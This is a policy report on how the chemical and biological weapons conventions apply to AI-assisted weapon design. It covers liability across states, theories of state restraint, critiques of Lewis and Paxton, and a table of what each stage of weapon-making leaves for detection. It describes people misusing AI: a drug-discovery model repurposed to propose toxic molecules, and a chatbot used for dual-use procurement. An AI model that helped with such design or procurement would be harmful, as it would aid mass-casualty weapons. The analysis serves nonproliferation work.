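# Regional and multilateral frameworks against AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons

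## The treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons

A chemical weapon uses a toxic chemical to kill, injure or incapacitate. A biological weapon uses living agents, such as bacteria and viruses, to cause disease in people, animals or plants. Toxins, such as ricin from the castor bean, have features of both. They are poisons that living organisms produce, but they do not multiply or spread from person to person, and chemists can make many of them without the organism. Nearly every state has renounced all of these weapons by treaty, and states support the treaties with inspections, regional agreements, export controls and procedures for investigating an attack.

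Most of that structure dates from a time when a weapons programme needed a building, staff and materials that an inspector or a spy might find. Governments now ask how well it works when an AI system can help someone design a weapon. In November 2026 the British government told members of the chemical weapons treaty that the norm against these weapons was under more pressure than at any time since they signed (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). It named AI as one source of that pressure but treated Russia's conduct as a much larger one.

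### What each treaty forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the oldest of the three global instruments, prohibits the use of poisonous gases and "bacteriological" methods in war, but not their development or stockpiling. Many states joined with reservations that they would be bound only towards other parties, and only until an enemy broke the ban. In practice, this made the Protocol a pledge not to use these weapons first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, and reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used gas against it.

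The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological and toxin weapons, and to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful purposes, but the convention has no inspectors to check that they comply. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Article I does not mention use, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol already dealt with that, but the parties agreed in 1996 that the convention effectively prohibits use as well.

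Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects the sites that states declare. *Article I*, reproduced on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), sets out the general obligations. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do any of this. This wording rules out retaliation with chemical weapons, a right that many states had reserved under the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

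Almost every state belongs to both conventions. The BWC has 189 parties. Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists the eight states outside it: Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The CWC had 193 parties when their annual conference opened on 23 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, counts four states outside the CWC: Israel, which has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not signed. Egypt and Israel are therefore the only states outside both conventions.

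### The general purpose criterion

Both conventions define their bans by purpose rather than by a closed list of substances. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Almost any closed list would be out of date within a few years, and many of the substances on it would have legitimate uses.

The BWC sets out the criterion in Article I, which bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". A vaccine laboratory may hold a dangerous virus, but a laboratory puts its government in breach if it holds the same virus with no peaceful purpose, or holds far more than its peaceful purpose requires.

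The CWC reaches the same result in two steps. Article I bans "chemical weapons", and Article II, which the OPCW publishes in full, defines them to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them), except those intended for purposes that the convention allows. Those purposes are peaceful work (such as industry, farming, research and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so a permitted purpose does not justify holding more of a chemical than it requires. Police may use tear gas on a riot, for example, but Article I prohibits its use as a method of warfare, as India's national authority for the treaty explains in NACWC's *Information About the Convention*.

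The CWC's three "schedules" list the chemicals that inspectors track, though people often mistake them for a list of everything the treaty bans. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* states that any chemical intended for weapons purposes counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed. The 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, for which the British government holds Russian operatives responsible, used a Novichok nerve agent, from a family that no schedule then included. The attack still violated the convention, and the parties added Novichok agents to the schedules the following year.

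The two conventions therefore cover new agents without new rules. Both forbid states to "develop" these weapons, and the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical applies whatever the chemical's origin or method of production. A new agent is banned as soon as someone begins to develop it for hostile purposes, whether the idea came from a chemist or a computer. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that developing chemical weapons violates the CWC with or without AI.

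The criterion's weakness is that it depends entirely on intention. Reinhold and colleagues describe an experiment in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took an AI model meant for finding drugs of low toxicity and used it to look for toxic molecules instead. The model produced 40,000 candidates, some with a predicted toxicity above that of the nerve agent VX. The company made none of them and aimed to warn people, so it is hard to see a breach. The same list would be a first step in developing a weapon if someone had drawn it up to poison people, so no one could identify a breach from the list alone.

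### From states to private persons

The CWC and the BWC bind only the states that join them. Private individuals can break only the national laws that carry out the conventions, so both conventions require their parties to pass such laws.

The CWC defines this duty more exactly. Under Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention prohibits the state from doing, and must back this with criminal penalties. It must also apply those penalties to its nationals wherever they act and give other parties legal assistance. The convention requires parties to cover only individuals ("natural persons") abroad, but some states go further. India's statute, for example, also covers the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies (Indian Kanoon, *Chemical Weapons Convention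 Act, 2000*, 2000).

Article IV of the BWC is less prescriptive. It requires each party to take whatever national measures are necessary to "prohibit and prevent" the forbidden activities within its territory, jurisdiction or control. It does not specifically require criminal law or cover a party's nationals abroad. According to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), the measures range from legislation and regulations to codes of conduct, so two states can both claim compliance with very different rules. However, Article IV goes further than the CWC's text by requiring states to "prevent" the activities, since a state can prohibit something and still do little to stop it.

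Some states have been slow to meet these duties. In 2005 the CWC's members called it imperative that those that had not yet passed the required laws do so. The OPCW's director-general was still reporting to members on "initial measures" in *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023).

Both treaties also ban assistance, so they reach beyond those who make or use a weapon. The CWC forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce "anyone", in any way, to do what the convention prohibits, and Article VII requires them to put that rule into national law, where it applies to private helpers. The BWC's wording on assistance is narrower. Article III forbids transfers to any recipient whatsoever, but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. The parties have since declared at review conferences that the article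 also covers recipients below the level of the state, but this is an agreed interpretation, and the text itself does not mention individuals.

### A user, a developer and a host in three states

Suppose that a private user in state A wants to hurt people and obtains a design for a toxic agent from an AI model, but has not yet started to make the agent. A company in state B built the model, which runs on a hosting company's servers in state C. All three states belong to both conventions and have passed the laws that the conventions require.

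The user's legal position is the clearest. He has begun to develop a weapon for a hostile purpose, and State A's law must make that a crime. If he is a citizen of a fourth state that belongs to the CWC, and the agent is a chemical or a toxin, that state's law must cover him too. It is less certain that a prosecutor could prove the crime. Offences that concern substances do not help much, because this user has no chemicals. Pakistan's ordinance, for example, as reproduced on the human rights website Derechos, punishes people who produce, acquire or transfer certain chemicals outside permitted purposes. The case would rest on the offence of developing a weapon, or on A's general law of attempt and preparation, and national laws differ on how early an attempt begins. State A has not breached its obligations, provided that it enforces its law.

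The legal position of the developer in B is less clear. B's law must prohibit private persons from helping to make chemical weapons, but helping is usually a crime only if the helper knew of the crime or meant to further it. A company that offers a general model to millions of people knows nothing about this user. Neither convention sets a standard of care for a company that releases a model after its own tests have shown that it would produce such designs. Civil liability is also uncertain. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) argue that existing law leaves it unclear whether developers would be liable for an attack that others carried out with their systems. They want the US government to impose strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. That might make developers more careful,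 but it would not support a claim for damages here, because the model has produced only a file and no one has been harmed.

State B has almost certainly not assisted the user, because in general international law a company's acts do not count as the state's unless the state directs or controls them. If the agent is biological, a better argument against B relies on the duty to "prevent" in Article IV of the BWC. A government that knows its companies release such models and does nothing has arguably not taken the necessary measures. This argument is respectable but untested, and the BWC has no court or standing body of its own to rule on it.

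State C must forbid prohibited activities anywhere on its territory, but it is unclear whether one took place there. The servers that produced the design are in C, while the person who requested it was in A, and only that person had a hostile purpose. Neither the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention nor the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention contains a test for this, so both states could claim jurisdiction and each could leave the matter to the other. The hosting company will often know even less than the developer about what its customers do. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, the user may not need a hosting company, and state C would then not be involved.

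The CWC requires C to give A "the appropriate form of legal assistance", so A can ask for the records of the session, although the word "appropriate" leaves C some room to refuse. If the servers were in a state outside the CWC, that state would have no such duty. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required all states to have laws against private actors acquiring these weapons, would still apply there, but like the CWC, it does not settle where a remote computation takes place.

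Neither the model nor the file appears to be a weapon under the present wording of the conventions, which cover physical things. The CWC's definition covers chemicals, munitions and devices, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. The BWC covers agents, toxins, and the weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use them. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues from the rules of treaty interpretation that both conventions already cover made-to-order DNA and RNA, but these are still molecules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) published a proposal to extend the definition of a biological weapon to digital systems and code designed to produce or activate biological agents for hostile purposes. The proposal implies that the present text does not clearly cover them.

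The proposal to widen the definition of "weapon" would change less than it seems to, because it keeps the test of purpose. Without that test, it would outlaw much of computational biology. The ban would cover a model trained to design weapons, but its maker already counts as developing weapons under the existing rules. The general model in state B, which has millions of innocent users, would pass the test and stay lawful. The conventions lack a rule on how careful its developer has to be, and a wider definition would not supply one.

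### Three separate questions

People debating whether the treaties "cover" AI tend to conflate three questions that have different answers. One is whether the law bans the act. Through the treaties or national law, it bans anyone from developing a chemical or biological weapon for hostile purposes, whether or not they use AI. The doubts above concern companies and states that are less directly involved.

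Detection is also uncertain. OPCW inspectors go mainly to sites that states have declared, and the BWC has no inspectors, so a file on a private computer would go unnoticed under either treaty. Even physical production can be hard to detect. Reinhold and colleagues point out that making the few grams or kilograms needed for an assassination or an act of sabotage leaves a small footprint, and that a state could hide such work behind a company that claims to be developing drugs.

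Finally, the law does not guarantee that anyone would respond to a violation. Reinhold and colleagues stress that enforcing the CWC is up to its member states. Syria's case, which did not involve AI, shows how enforcement can fail. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's chapter *Chemical weapons and security threats*, Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a programme that outsiders believed had been eliminated by 2016. OPCW investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons on several occasions since 2014. The other members tried for about a decade to bring Syria into compliance and failed. The situation changed in 2025, when a new Syrian government promised to cooperate.

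## Why most states do not use these weapons

Weak enforcement cannot be the main reason most states keep to the ban, and many of them have had the means to break it. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Paxton (2024) cites a survey of the public evidence on biological weapons since 1915. Of 44 countries that had come under suspicion, 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one and 18 never had one. Historians know of only a handful that went on to use the weapons. Armies have used chemical weapons more often, but the great powers left enormous stocks unused through the Second World War and the Cold War.

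Scholars attribute this restraint to moral stigma, fear of retaliation or the weapons' low military value. An AI tool that makes the weapons easier to design would undermine only some of these reasons, so its effect on restraint depends on which explanation is right.

### Stigma, retaliation and low military value

The stigma account comes mainly from Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that nothing about gas itself explains why governments treat it differently from explosives, which can kill just as horribly. They trace its special status to a series of historical accidents. The Hague Conference of 1899 banned asphyxiating shells before anyone had made one, largely because the delegates thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, lobbyists in the United States and Britain exaggerated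 the danger of gas to win tariffs for the chemical industry and save the armies' gas departments, but the scare helped the campaign for a ban. Diplomats could present the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as restating an old rule, and governments gradually came to regard abstaining from gas as part of being a civilised state.

This account assumes that leaders care how they see themselves and how other governments see them. If it is correct, AI alone should change little, because the stigma attaches to poison and disease, not to the tools used to produce them. The stigma could still weaken if a government persuaded others that some new agent did not count as a chemical or biological weapon, perhaps because it disabled people without killing them. Stigma would also do little to prevent an attack that no one could trace, since there would be no one to condemn.

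Fear of retaliation in kind deters an attacker only if the victim has similar weapons, the attacker is vulnerable to them, and the victim knows whom to strike. AI would affect this deterrent if it helped an attacker hide or gave one side much better protection. But the first condition mostly no longer holds, because members of the chemical and biological weapons treaties have renounced the stocks they might have used to retaliate. An attacker now has more reason to fear sanctions, conventional forces or, in a few cases, nuclear weapons.

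A third explanation is that states abstain because the weapons are not very useful. Wind disperses gas, masks protect against it, and an army that uses it has to operate on contaminated ground. Disease acts slowly and may spread to the attacker's own side. AI bears most directly on this explanation because technology can change the facts it depends on. A weapon with more predictable effects would be more tempting. Price and Tannenwald reject the idea that the chemical taboo originated in the weapons' low value, because military establishments have often judged that gas would be useful in particular circumstances.

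### The Second World War

In the Second World War, the main European armies had large stocks of gas but almost never used it in battle. According to Price and Tannenwald, historians broadly agree on three causes: the two sides threatened each other with retaliation, governments disliked gas and were supported in this by public opinion and the Geneva Protocol, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald add that the armed forces were unready largely because of this dislike, since officers never made such a disreputable weapon a normal part of their equipment.

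They also argue that stigma made governments fear gas more than incendiary bombing. This argument is less convincing, because a government whose cities are already being bombed has good reason to avoid gas attacks as well, whatever it thinks of gas morally.

Fear of retaliation explains the German army's restraint in the Second World War much better than conscience does. The Nazi government murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps, but its army did not use gas on the battlefield. Germany was the only belligerent with large stocks of nerve agents, but its leaders wrongly believed that the Allies had them too.

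The Pacific war offers better evidence for stigma. Price and Tannenwald point out that American forces did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where it would have been extremely effective and where they had no retaliation to fear. They may overstate the lack of risk, since Japan could still have retaliated against China. The restraint was also fragile. In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas to reduce American losses, but Japan surrendered before the United States acted on the proposal. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) uses Marshall's proposal to argue that a taboo constrains individual leaders much less when it conflicts with another norm they accept.

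Japan used chemical and biological weapons in China. Its army used gas repeatedly from 1937. Its biological warfare units, the best known being Unit 731, spread plague, cholera and other diseases in several campaigns, mainly between 1940 and 1942. Estimates of the death toll vary enormously, partly because epidemics were already common in wartime China, but the attacks are not in serious doubt. A Tokyo court accepted in 2002 that they had taken place, although it refused to award the victims compensation.

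Fear of retaliation explains well why Japan used chemical and biological weapons against China rather than the United States. China could not retaliate in kind, but the United States could, and in 1942 President Roosevelt publicly threatened to do so if Japan kept using gas against the Chinese. The weapons' low military value explains Japan's conduct less well. By some accounts, Japan's biological attacks in 1942 made thousands of its own soldiers ill. That should have discouraged further use, but the biological programme continued until 1945.

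Stigma did not protect the Chinese from Japan. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo developed as a rule among "civilised" nations and protected others much less, which may explain why. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to be considered a civilised nation. Japanese contempt for the Chinese fits the same pattern.

### The Iran-Iraq war

Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983 and soon added nerve agents. In 1988 its forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in the Iraqi town of Halabja. For most of the war Iran had little or no ability to retaliate with chemical weapons. Its infantry attacked in large numbers, often without good protection, and many historians believe that gas helped Iraq break up these attacks and later retake lost ground. If gas worked this well against poorly protected troops, chemical weapons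 do not always have low military value.

In 1991 Iraq still had chemical weapons, and by then biological ones, but it did not use them against the American-led coalition, whose troops were better protected than Iran's had been and whose governments could have destroyed the regime. The change of enemy explains this restraint more easily than a change of moral outlook would.

The taboo did not stop Iraq from using gas in its war with Iran, but it did affect how Iraq talked about it. Price and Tannenwald recount that Iraq admitted nothing until the last year of the war, and even then professed support for the general rule while claiming an exception for the defence of its territory. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, told critics that they lived on "a civilized continent". Earlier users and advocates had defended gas itself. Germany argued that its use of chlorine in the First World War was no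 crueller than shellfire, and in the debate over the Geneva Protocol the American senator David Reed argued that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Price and Tannenwald reasonably take Iraq's failure to revive that argument as evidence that the norm had hardened.

Across these wars, inability to retaliate is the best predictor of who became a victim, but it does not explain why strong states have so often spared weak ones. Price and Tannenwald list Korea, Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as wars in which the stronger side did not have to fear retaliation in kind and still did not use chemical weapons. American forces did, however, use tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam, and Washington accused Soviet forces of using toxic agents in Afghanistan. Still, neither superpower used its main lethal stocks against its opponents the way Iraq did, and stigma explains that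 restraint much better than fear does.

### How a norm survives a breach

A norm can survive violations, as laws against theft do. Price (2013) takes this idea from earlier theorists, who test whether a norm is still valid by looking at how violators justify themselves and how others respond. A government that denies using gas concedes that using it is shameful. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price observed that users who would not acknowledge using the weapons helped to mark them as aberrant. Other governments then have to condemn the use and penalize it in some way.

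States have often responded poorly to the use of these weapons. The United States gave the leaders of Unit 731 immunity from prosecution in return for their data, and only the Soviet Union tried members of Japan's biological warfare units for their attacks. Price describes the reaction to Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s as tepid, consistent with a long habit of quietly tolerating the use of gas outside the industrialised world. Yet governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention a few years later, and Price thought the outcry over Syria's use of sarin in 2013 had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons.

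If denial, condemnation and even a neglected breach that leads to a treaty all confirm the norm, it is hard to see what would count against it. Price does offer one test, which is whether other governments follow the violator's example. He saw no rush to imitate Syria, but thought more governments might copy the United States' use of torture under George W. Bush. His earlier work with Tannenwald implies that the norm would also be eroding if governments started to defend the weapons openly as legitimate, or if armies began to treat them as standard equipment.

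The war in Ukraine gives mixed results on these tests. Britain says that Russia systematically uses riot control agents and other toxic chemicals there, and Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. Before the November 2026 session of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members, Fenin (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper Izvestia (*Следствие везли*) that Moscow would present material there on Ukrainian violations. Both sides therefore still appeal to the ban. Russia has also suffered diplomatically. In that month's election for the treaty's Executive Council, it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, and missed a seat for the fourth time running, according to Ukraine's foreign minister in Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді*. The defeat is embarrassing but does little harm to a state at war.

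The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* cites the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use worldwide as a visible result of the erosion of the norm against these weapons. Allegations are a poor measure of that erosion because they may increase either when use increases or when governments find accusations more useful, which requires a norm that still carries weight. Routine use would be stronger evidence. If Russian units do use riot control agents as a normal tactic, as Britain says, then an army has begun to make toxic chemicals part of ordinary warfare, starting with ones that police forces may lawfully use.

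### James Lewis's case against an AI agreement

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in August 2026, James Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable, difficult to deploy and just as likely to infect the attacker. He accepts that AI may help people design more sophisticated weapons, but argues that the practical difficulties and the reasons not to use them remain.

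Lewis also thinks that an international agreement on AI and biological weapons is out of reach. The great powers would first have to see the same threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and agree that it needed action. He finds China and Russia unwilling to discuss the matter seriously. The talks would also have to be small, because every extra participant makes agreement harder. He therefore rules out the United Nations as a starting point and does not want companies to take part as equals of states.

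Lewis supports the first argument by incorrectly claiming that no one has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. The salad bar presumably refers to the 1984 attack in Oregon, in which members of a religious sect gave more than 700 people food poisoning. If the subway car refers to the 1995 attack in Tokyo, the weapon was sarin, a chemical. The claim omits Japan's attacks in China, which were by far the largest of modern times. It also omits the German agents who infected horses and mules bound for the Allies in the First World War, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

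Lewis needs only the weaker claim that use is rare, which is true. But the Japanese case contradicts his history and weakens his explanation. Japan's commanders knew from experience that disease was hard to control, but kept using it against an enemy who could not retaliate. The danger of infecting one's own side also applies mainly to contagious agents, and much less to toxins. His argument is strongest for germs that could cause a pandemic. In an essay in Paxton's collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal conclude that such germs spread too easily and uncontrollably to be useful to any state for attack or deterrence. For other agents, Lewis assumes that AI will help with design but will not make them easier to use. He may be right, but he offers no evidence.

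His conditions for an agreement fit some of the history. The United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the text of the Biological Weapons Convention between themselves, and nearly all other states joined later, so a small negotiation can produce a treaty with a very large membership. The early bans on gas fit less well. According to Price and Tannenwald, delegates accepted them in 1899 and again at the Washington conference of 1921-22 partly because they expected them to have little effect. A shared sense of danger may be necessary for a treaty with demanding obligations, but governments have signed less demanding declarations without it. Those declarations later became the basis of a serious norm, although the 1899 declaration did not prevent the gas warfare of 1915 to 1918.

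Lewis was too pessimistic about China's willingness to talk. Three months before his article, Beijing had confirmed that Presidents Trump and Xi would launch a dialogue on AI (The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). Analysts quoted there named AI-designed biological weapons among the concerns the two leaders shared. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). By November the aims of the talks included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*), though Mint's list did not mention biological weapons.

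In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former American official Chris McGuire suggests that these limited results may be close to the most that the two countries can agree on. He looks right about formal treaties. The two leaders later agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement records this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also continues to oppose any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Yet in 2025 he told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with AI. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treated the promise as an opportunity for the convention's members. Washington may be readier to support an existing treaty than to negotiate a new one on AI.

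### Acting on what a rival might have

Lewis mainly asks whether a government would use a biological weapon, while Nathan Paxton, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), asks why a government would want one. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, Paxton agrees that these weapons are slow and unpredictable, but argues that a state's interest in them comes from its wider strategy, and therefore from what it believes about its rivals.

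Paxton relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that leaders act on their reading of ambiguous signals more than on objective facts. They tend to assume the worst, and suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. American politicians and executives say that the United States must keep its lead in AI and shut China out. Some prominent people also put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Leaders in Beijing who hear both messages could conclude that a rival is trying to monopolise a terrible weapon, whether or not AI can produce one, and might then reconsider American intentions in biology too.

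AI could create a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in ways that alarm the first. Suppose state A uses AI to predict which new agents an enemy could make, so that it can prepare vaccines, as the Biological Weapons Convention allows. State B sees only that the rival with the best models is studying dangerous agents in secret, so it starts a secret protective programme. State A discovers this programme and concludes that state B is seeking a weapon. Both governments now have the staff and data to develop one quickly, although neither wanted to.

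Reassurance is particularly difficult here. In another essay in Paxton's collection, Tristan Volpe places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verifiable cooperation, because it is used throughout the civilian and military economies and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. AI makes this worse because outsiders cannot easily see what a rival's unreleased models can do. Analysts at INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, add that a state could use fabricated or distorted surveillance data to accuse a competitor of violating the convention, and might then cite the accusation to justify military escalation.

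Paxton's account of China is conjecture, and he offers no evidence that Beijing has changed its view of American biological research. There are good precedents, however, for states acting on weak or mistaken suspicions about another country's weapons. Britain and the United States built biological weapons programmes during the Second World War partly because they feared a German one, when Germany had hardly any offensive programme. Veterans of the secret Soviet programme later said they had assumed the Americans were running one too. Lewis mentions a third case but does not draw this lesson from it. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, relying on a soil sample and other intelligence that has held up poorly. Lewis calls this inadvertent and says the suspicion concerned biological weapons, but the strike was deliberate and the main suspicion concerned a nerve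 agent.

Lewis and Paxton could both be right. Most states that built biological weapons never used them, so the disincentives Lewis describes may deter use while mutual suspicion leads states to start new programmes. Those programmes would be dangerous even if no government ordered an attack, because laboratories have accidents and staff can steal what they work on.

### Why private actors need a different approach

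Stigma among states does little to restrain a terrorist group. Governments that use a banned weapon can lose allies, trade and votes in international bodies, but a group that sets out to horrify people may find the stigma attractive because it draws attention. Some groups depend on sympathisers whom a poison attack would repel, but policy should not rely on this.

Retaliation is also a weak threat against a small group, which may have no territory to strike and whose members may expect to die. Such a group does not need to win battles, so an attack too slow or unpredictable to be useful to an army might still suit it well.

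A framework has to work through prevention when dealing with private actors. In Paxton's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that the best strategy against such actors is to limit their capabilities by restricting their access to resources and expertise. This does not work reliably against states, which have too much money and too many legitimate laboratories, so Yassif, Korol and Kane recommend changing governments' intentions through transparency, better attribution (establishing who was responsible for an attack) and penalties.

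A government that gains a new capability may still have several reasons not to use it, but for a determined private group, the lack of capability may be the only obstacle. AI therefore poses a more direct problem with private actors. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, had money and trained scientists but still failed in its attempts to use biological weapons.

The threats from states and private actors overlap when the private actor works for a state. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, a US defensive programme gave him the material and the skill, and no norm between governments would have stopped him.

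## What AI changes in weapon-making and what can still be observed

If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender already had the material and the skill. Most people who might want a chemical or biological weapon have neither, so AI matters to the extent that it supplies what they lack. How much it helps depends on whether they are forming the intent, choosing a design, acquiring materials and equipment, producing the agent or delivering it. A tool that helps a lot with one of these steps may be useless for the next.

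### Chatbots, design tools and automated laboratories

Warnings about AI and weapons often group together tools that do very different jobs. General chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language, and a beginner can use them. They can explain a published procedure, suggest why an experiment went wrong or draft a purchase order.

Biological design tools are AI models, trained on biological data, that predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological structures. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that AI and such tools can together design a DNA sequence, which someone can then turn into physical DNA. The output is a string of letters or a molecular structure, so it is little use to anyone without a laboratory and the training to work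 in one.

Automated laboratories use machines to do the manual work of experiments. In cloud laboratories, customers order experiments remotely, and few people work at the bench. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) described Coscientist, an early AI agent that used the technology behind chatbots to plan chemical experiments and run them on robotic equipment. Its developers warned that it could be misused.

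These differences affect how easy it is to detect misuse. The company that hosts a chatbot can usually read what users type. A design tool run on a private computer may leave nothing for an outsider to examine. A cloud laboratory runs the customer's experiment on its own premises.

### What each stage leaves behind

| Stage | What AI may make easier | What trace remains | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
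| Intent | Little directly, though a plan may look more feasible to someone with an AI adviser | Threats, messages, earlier crimes, chat records | Associates, police, intelligence services, AI companies |
| Design | Searching and explaining the literature, proposing molecules or genetic sequences | Records on the servers of a hosted model, but almost nothing if the model runs on the user's own computer | AI and computing companies, if anyone |
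| Acquisition | Finding suppliers, comparing products, writing orders | Orders, payments, licences, shipments | Sellers of chemicals, DNA and equipment, banks, customs and licensing officials |
| Production | Planning experiments, diagnosing failures, running automated equipment | Premises, equipment, waste, smells, accidents, illness among staff | Staff, neighbours, cloud laboratories, safety regulators, and inspectors if the state has declared the site |
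| Delivery | Planning and calculation | Tests, equipment, and later casualties and samples | Police, hospitals, public health agencies, international investigators |

AI most clearly helps with weapon design, which leaves the least evidence. Its help is less certain with production and delivery, which leave much more.

Purchases leave records, but each one can look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude, the company's AI model, to find suppliers and write tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found the activity hard to identify because each request seemed mundane. The goods had nothing to do with chemical or biological weapons, but purchases for those weapons can be hard to identify for the same reason.

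Intent may also respond to what AI makes possible. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, cites research finding that terrorists prefer accessible, reliable technology, which helps explain why they keep returning to guns and vehicles. They are also good at adopting what others have invented. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved chemical or biological weapons, but a group that avoids such weapons because they are unreliable might reconsider if they became more reliable.

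### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but its biological programme failed completely. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews that a team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, conducted with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology and another senior member was a doctor, but neither had much practice with bacteria. The cult produced many tonnes of liquid and sprayed it around Tokyo and other targets. No one is known to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

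Specialists attribute much of this failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not supply. An experienced microbiologist notices that a culture looks or smells wrong before any test confirms it, a skill learned by working beside someone who already had it. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report carried on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes Danzig as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." He thought chemistry was more forgiving because a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's sarin killed 20 people in two attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995.

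Chemical weapons are also hard to make. Between 2015 and 2017 the Islamic State ruled a large territory and taxed its inhabitants, yet Bergen reports that it produced mustard gas only at low concentrations. By contrast, the sender of the anthrax letters had hardly any organisation behind him, if the FBI identified the right man. Skill and access to material therefore appear to matter more than money.

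Aum is a single, very unusual case, and Bleek warns against generalising too freely from it. He thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and that it would have failed at several later steps if it had. Some of its failures came from a lack of knowledge. The senior members who ran the weapons projects often exaggerated their progress to please Shoko Asahara, the cult's founder, and a competent adviser could have told him that the product was worthless. Other failures came from poor practical skills and equipment, and advice alone would have helped less with those. Today's chatbots can plausibly provide the missing knowledge, but studies would have to test whether they can also help with the practical problems.

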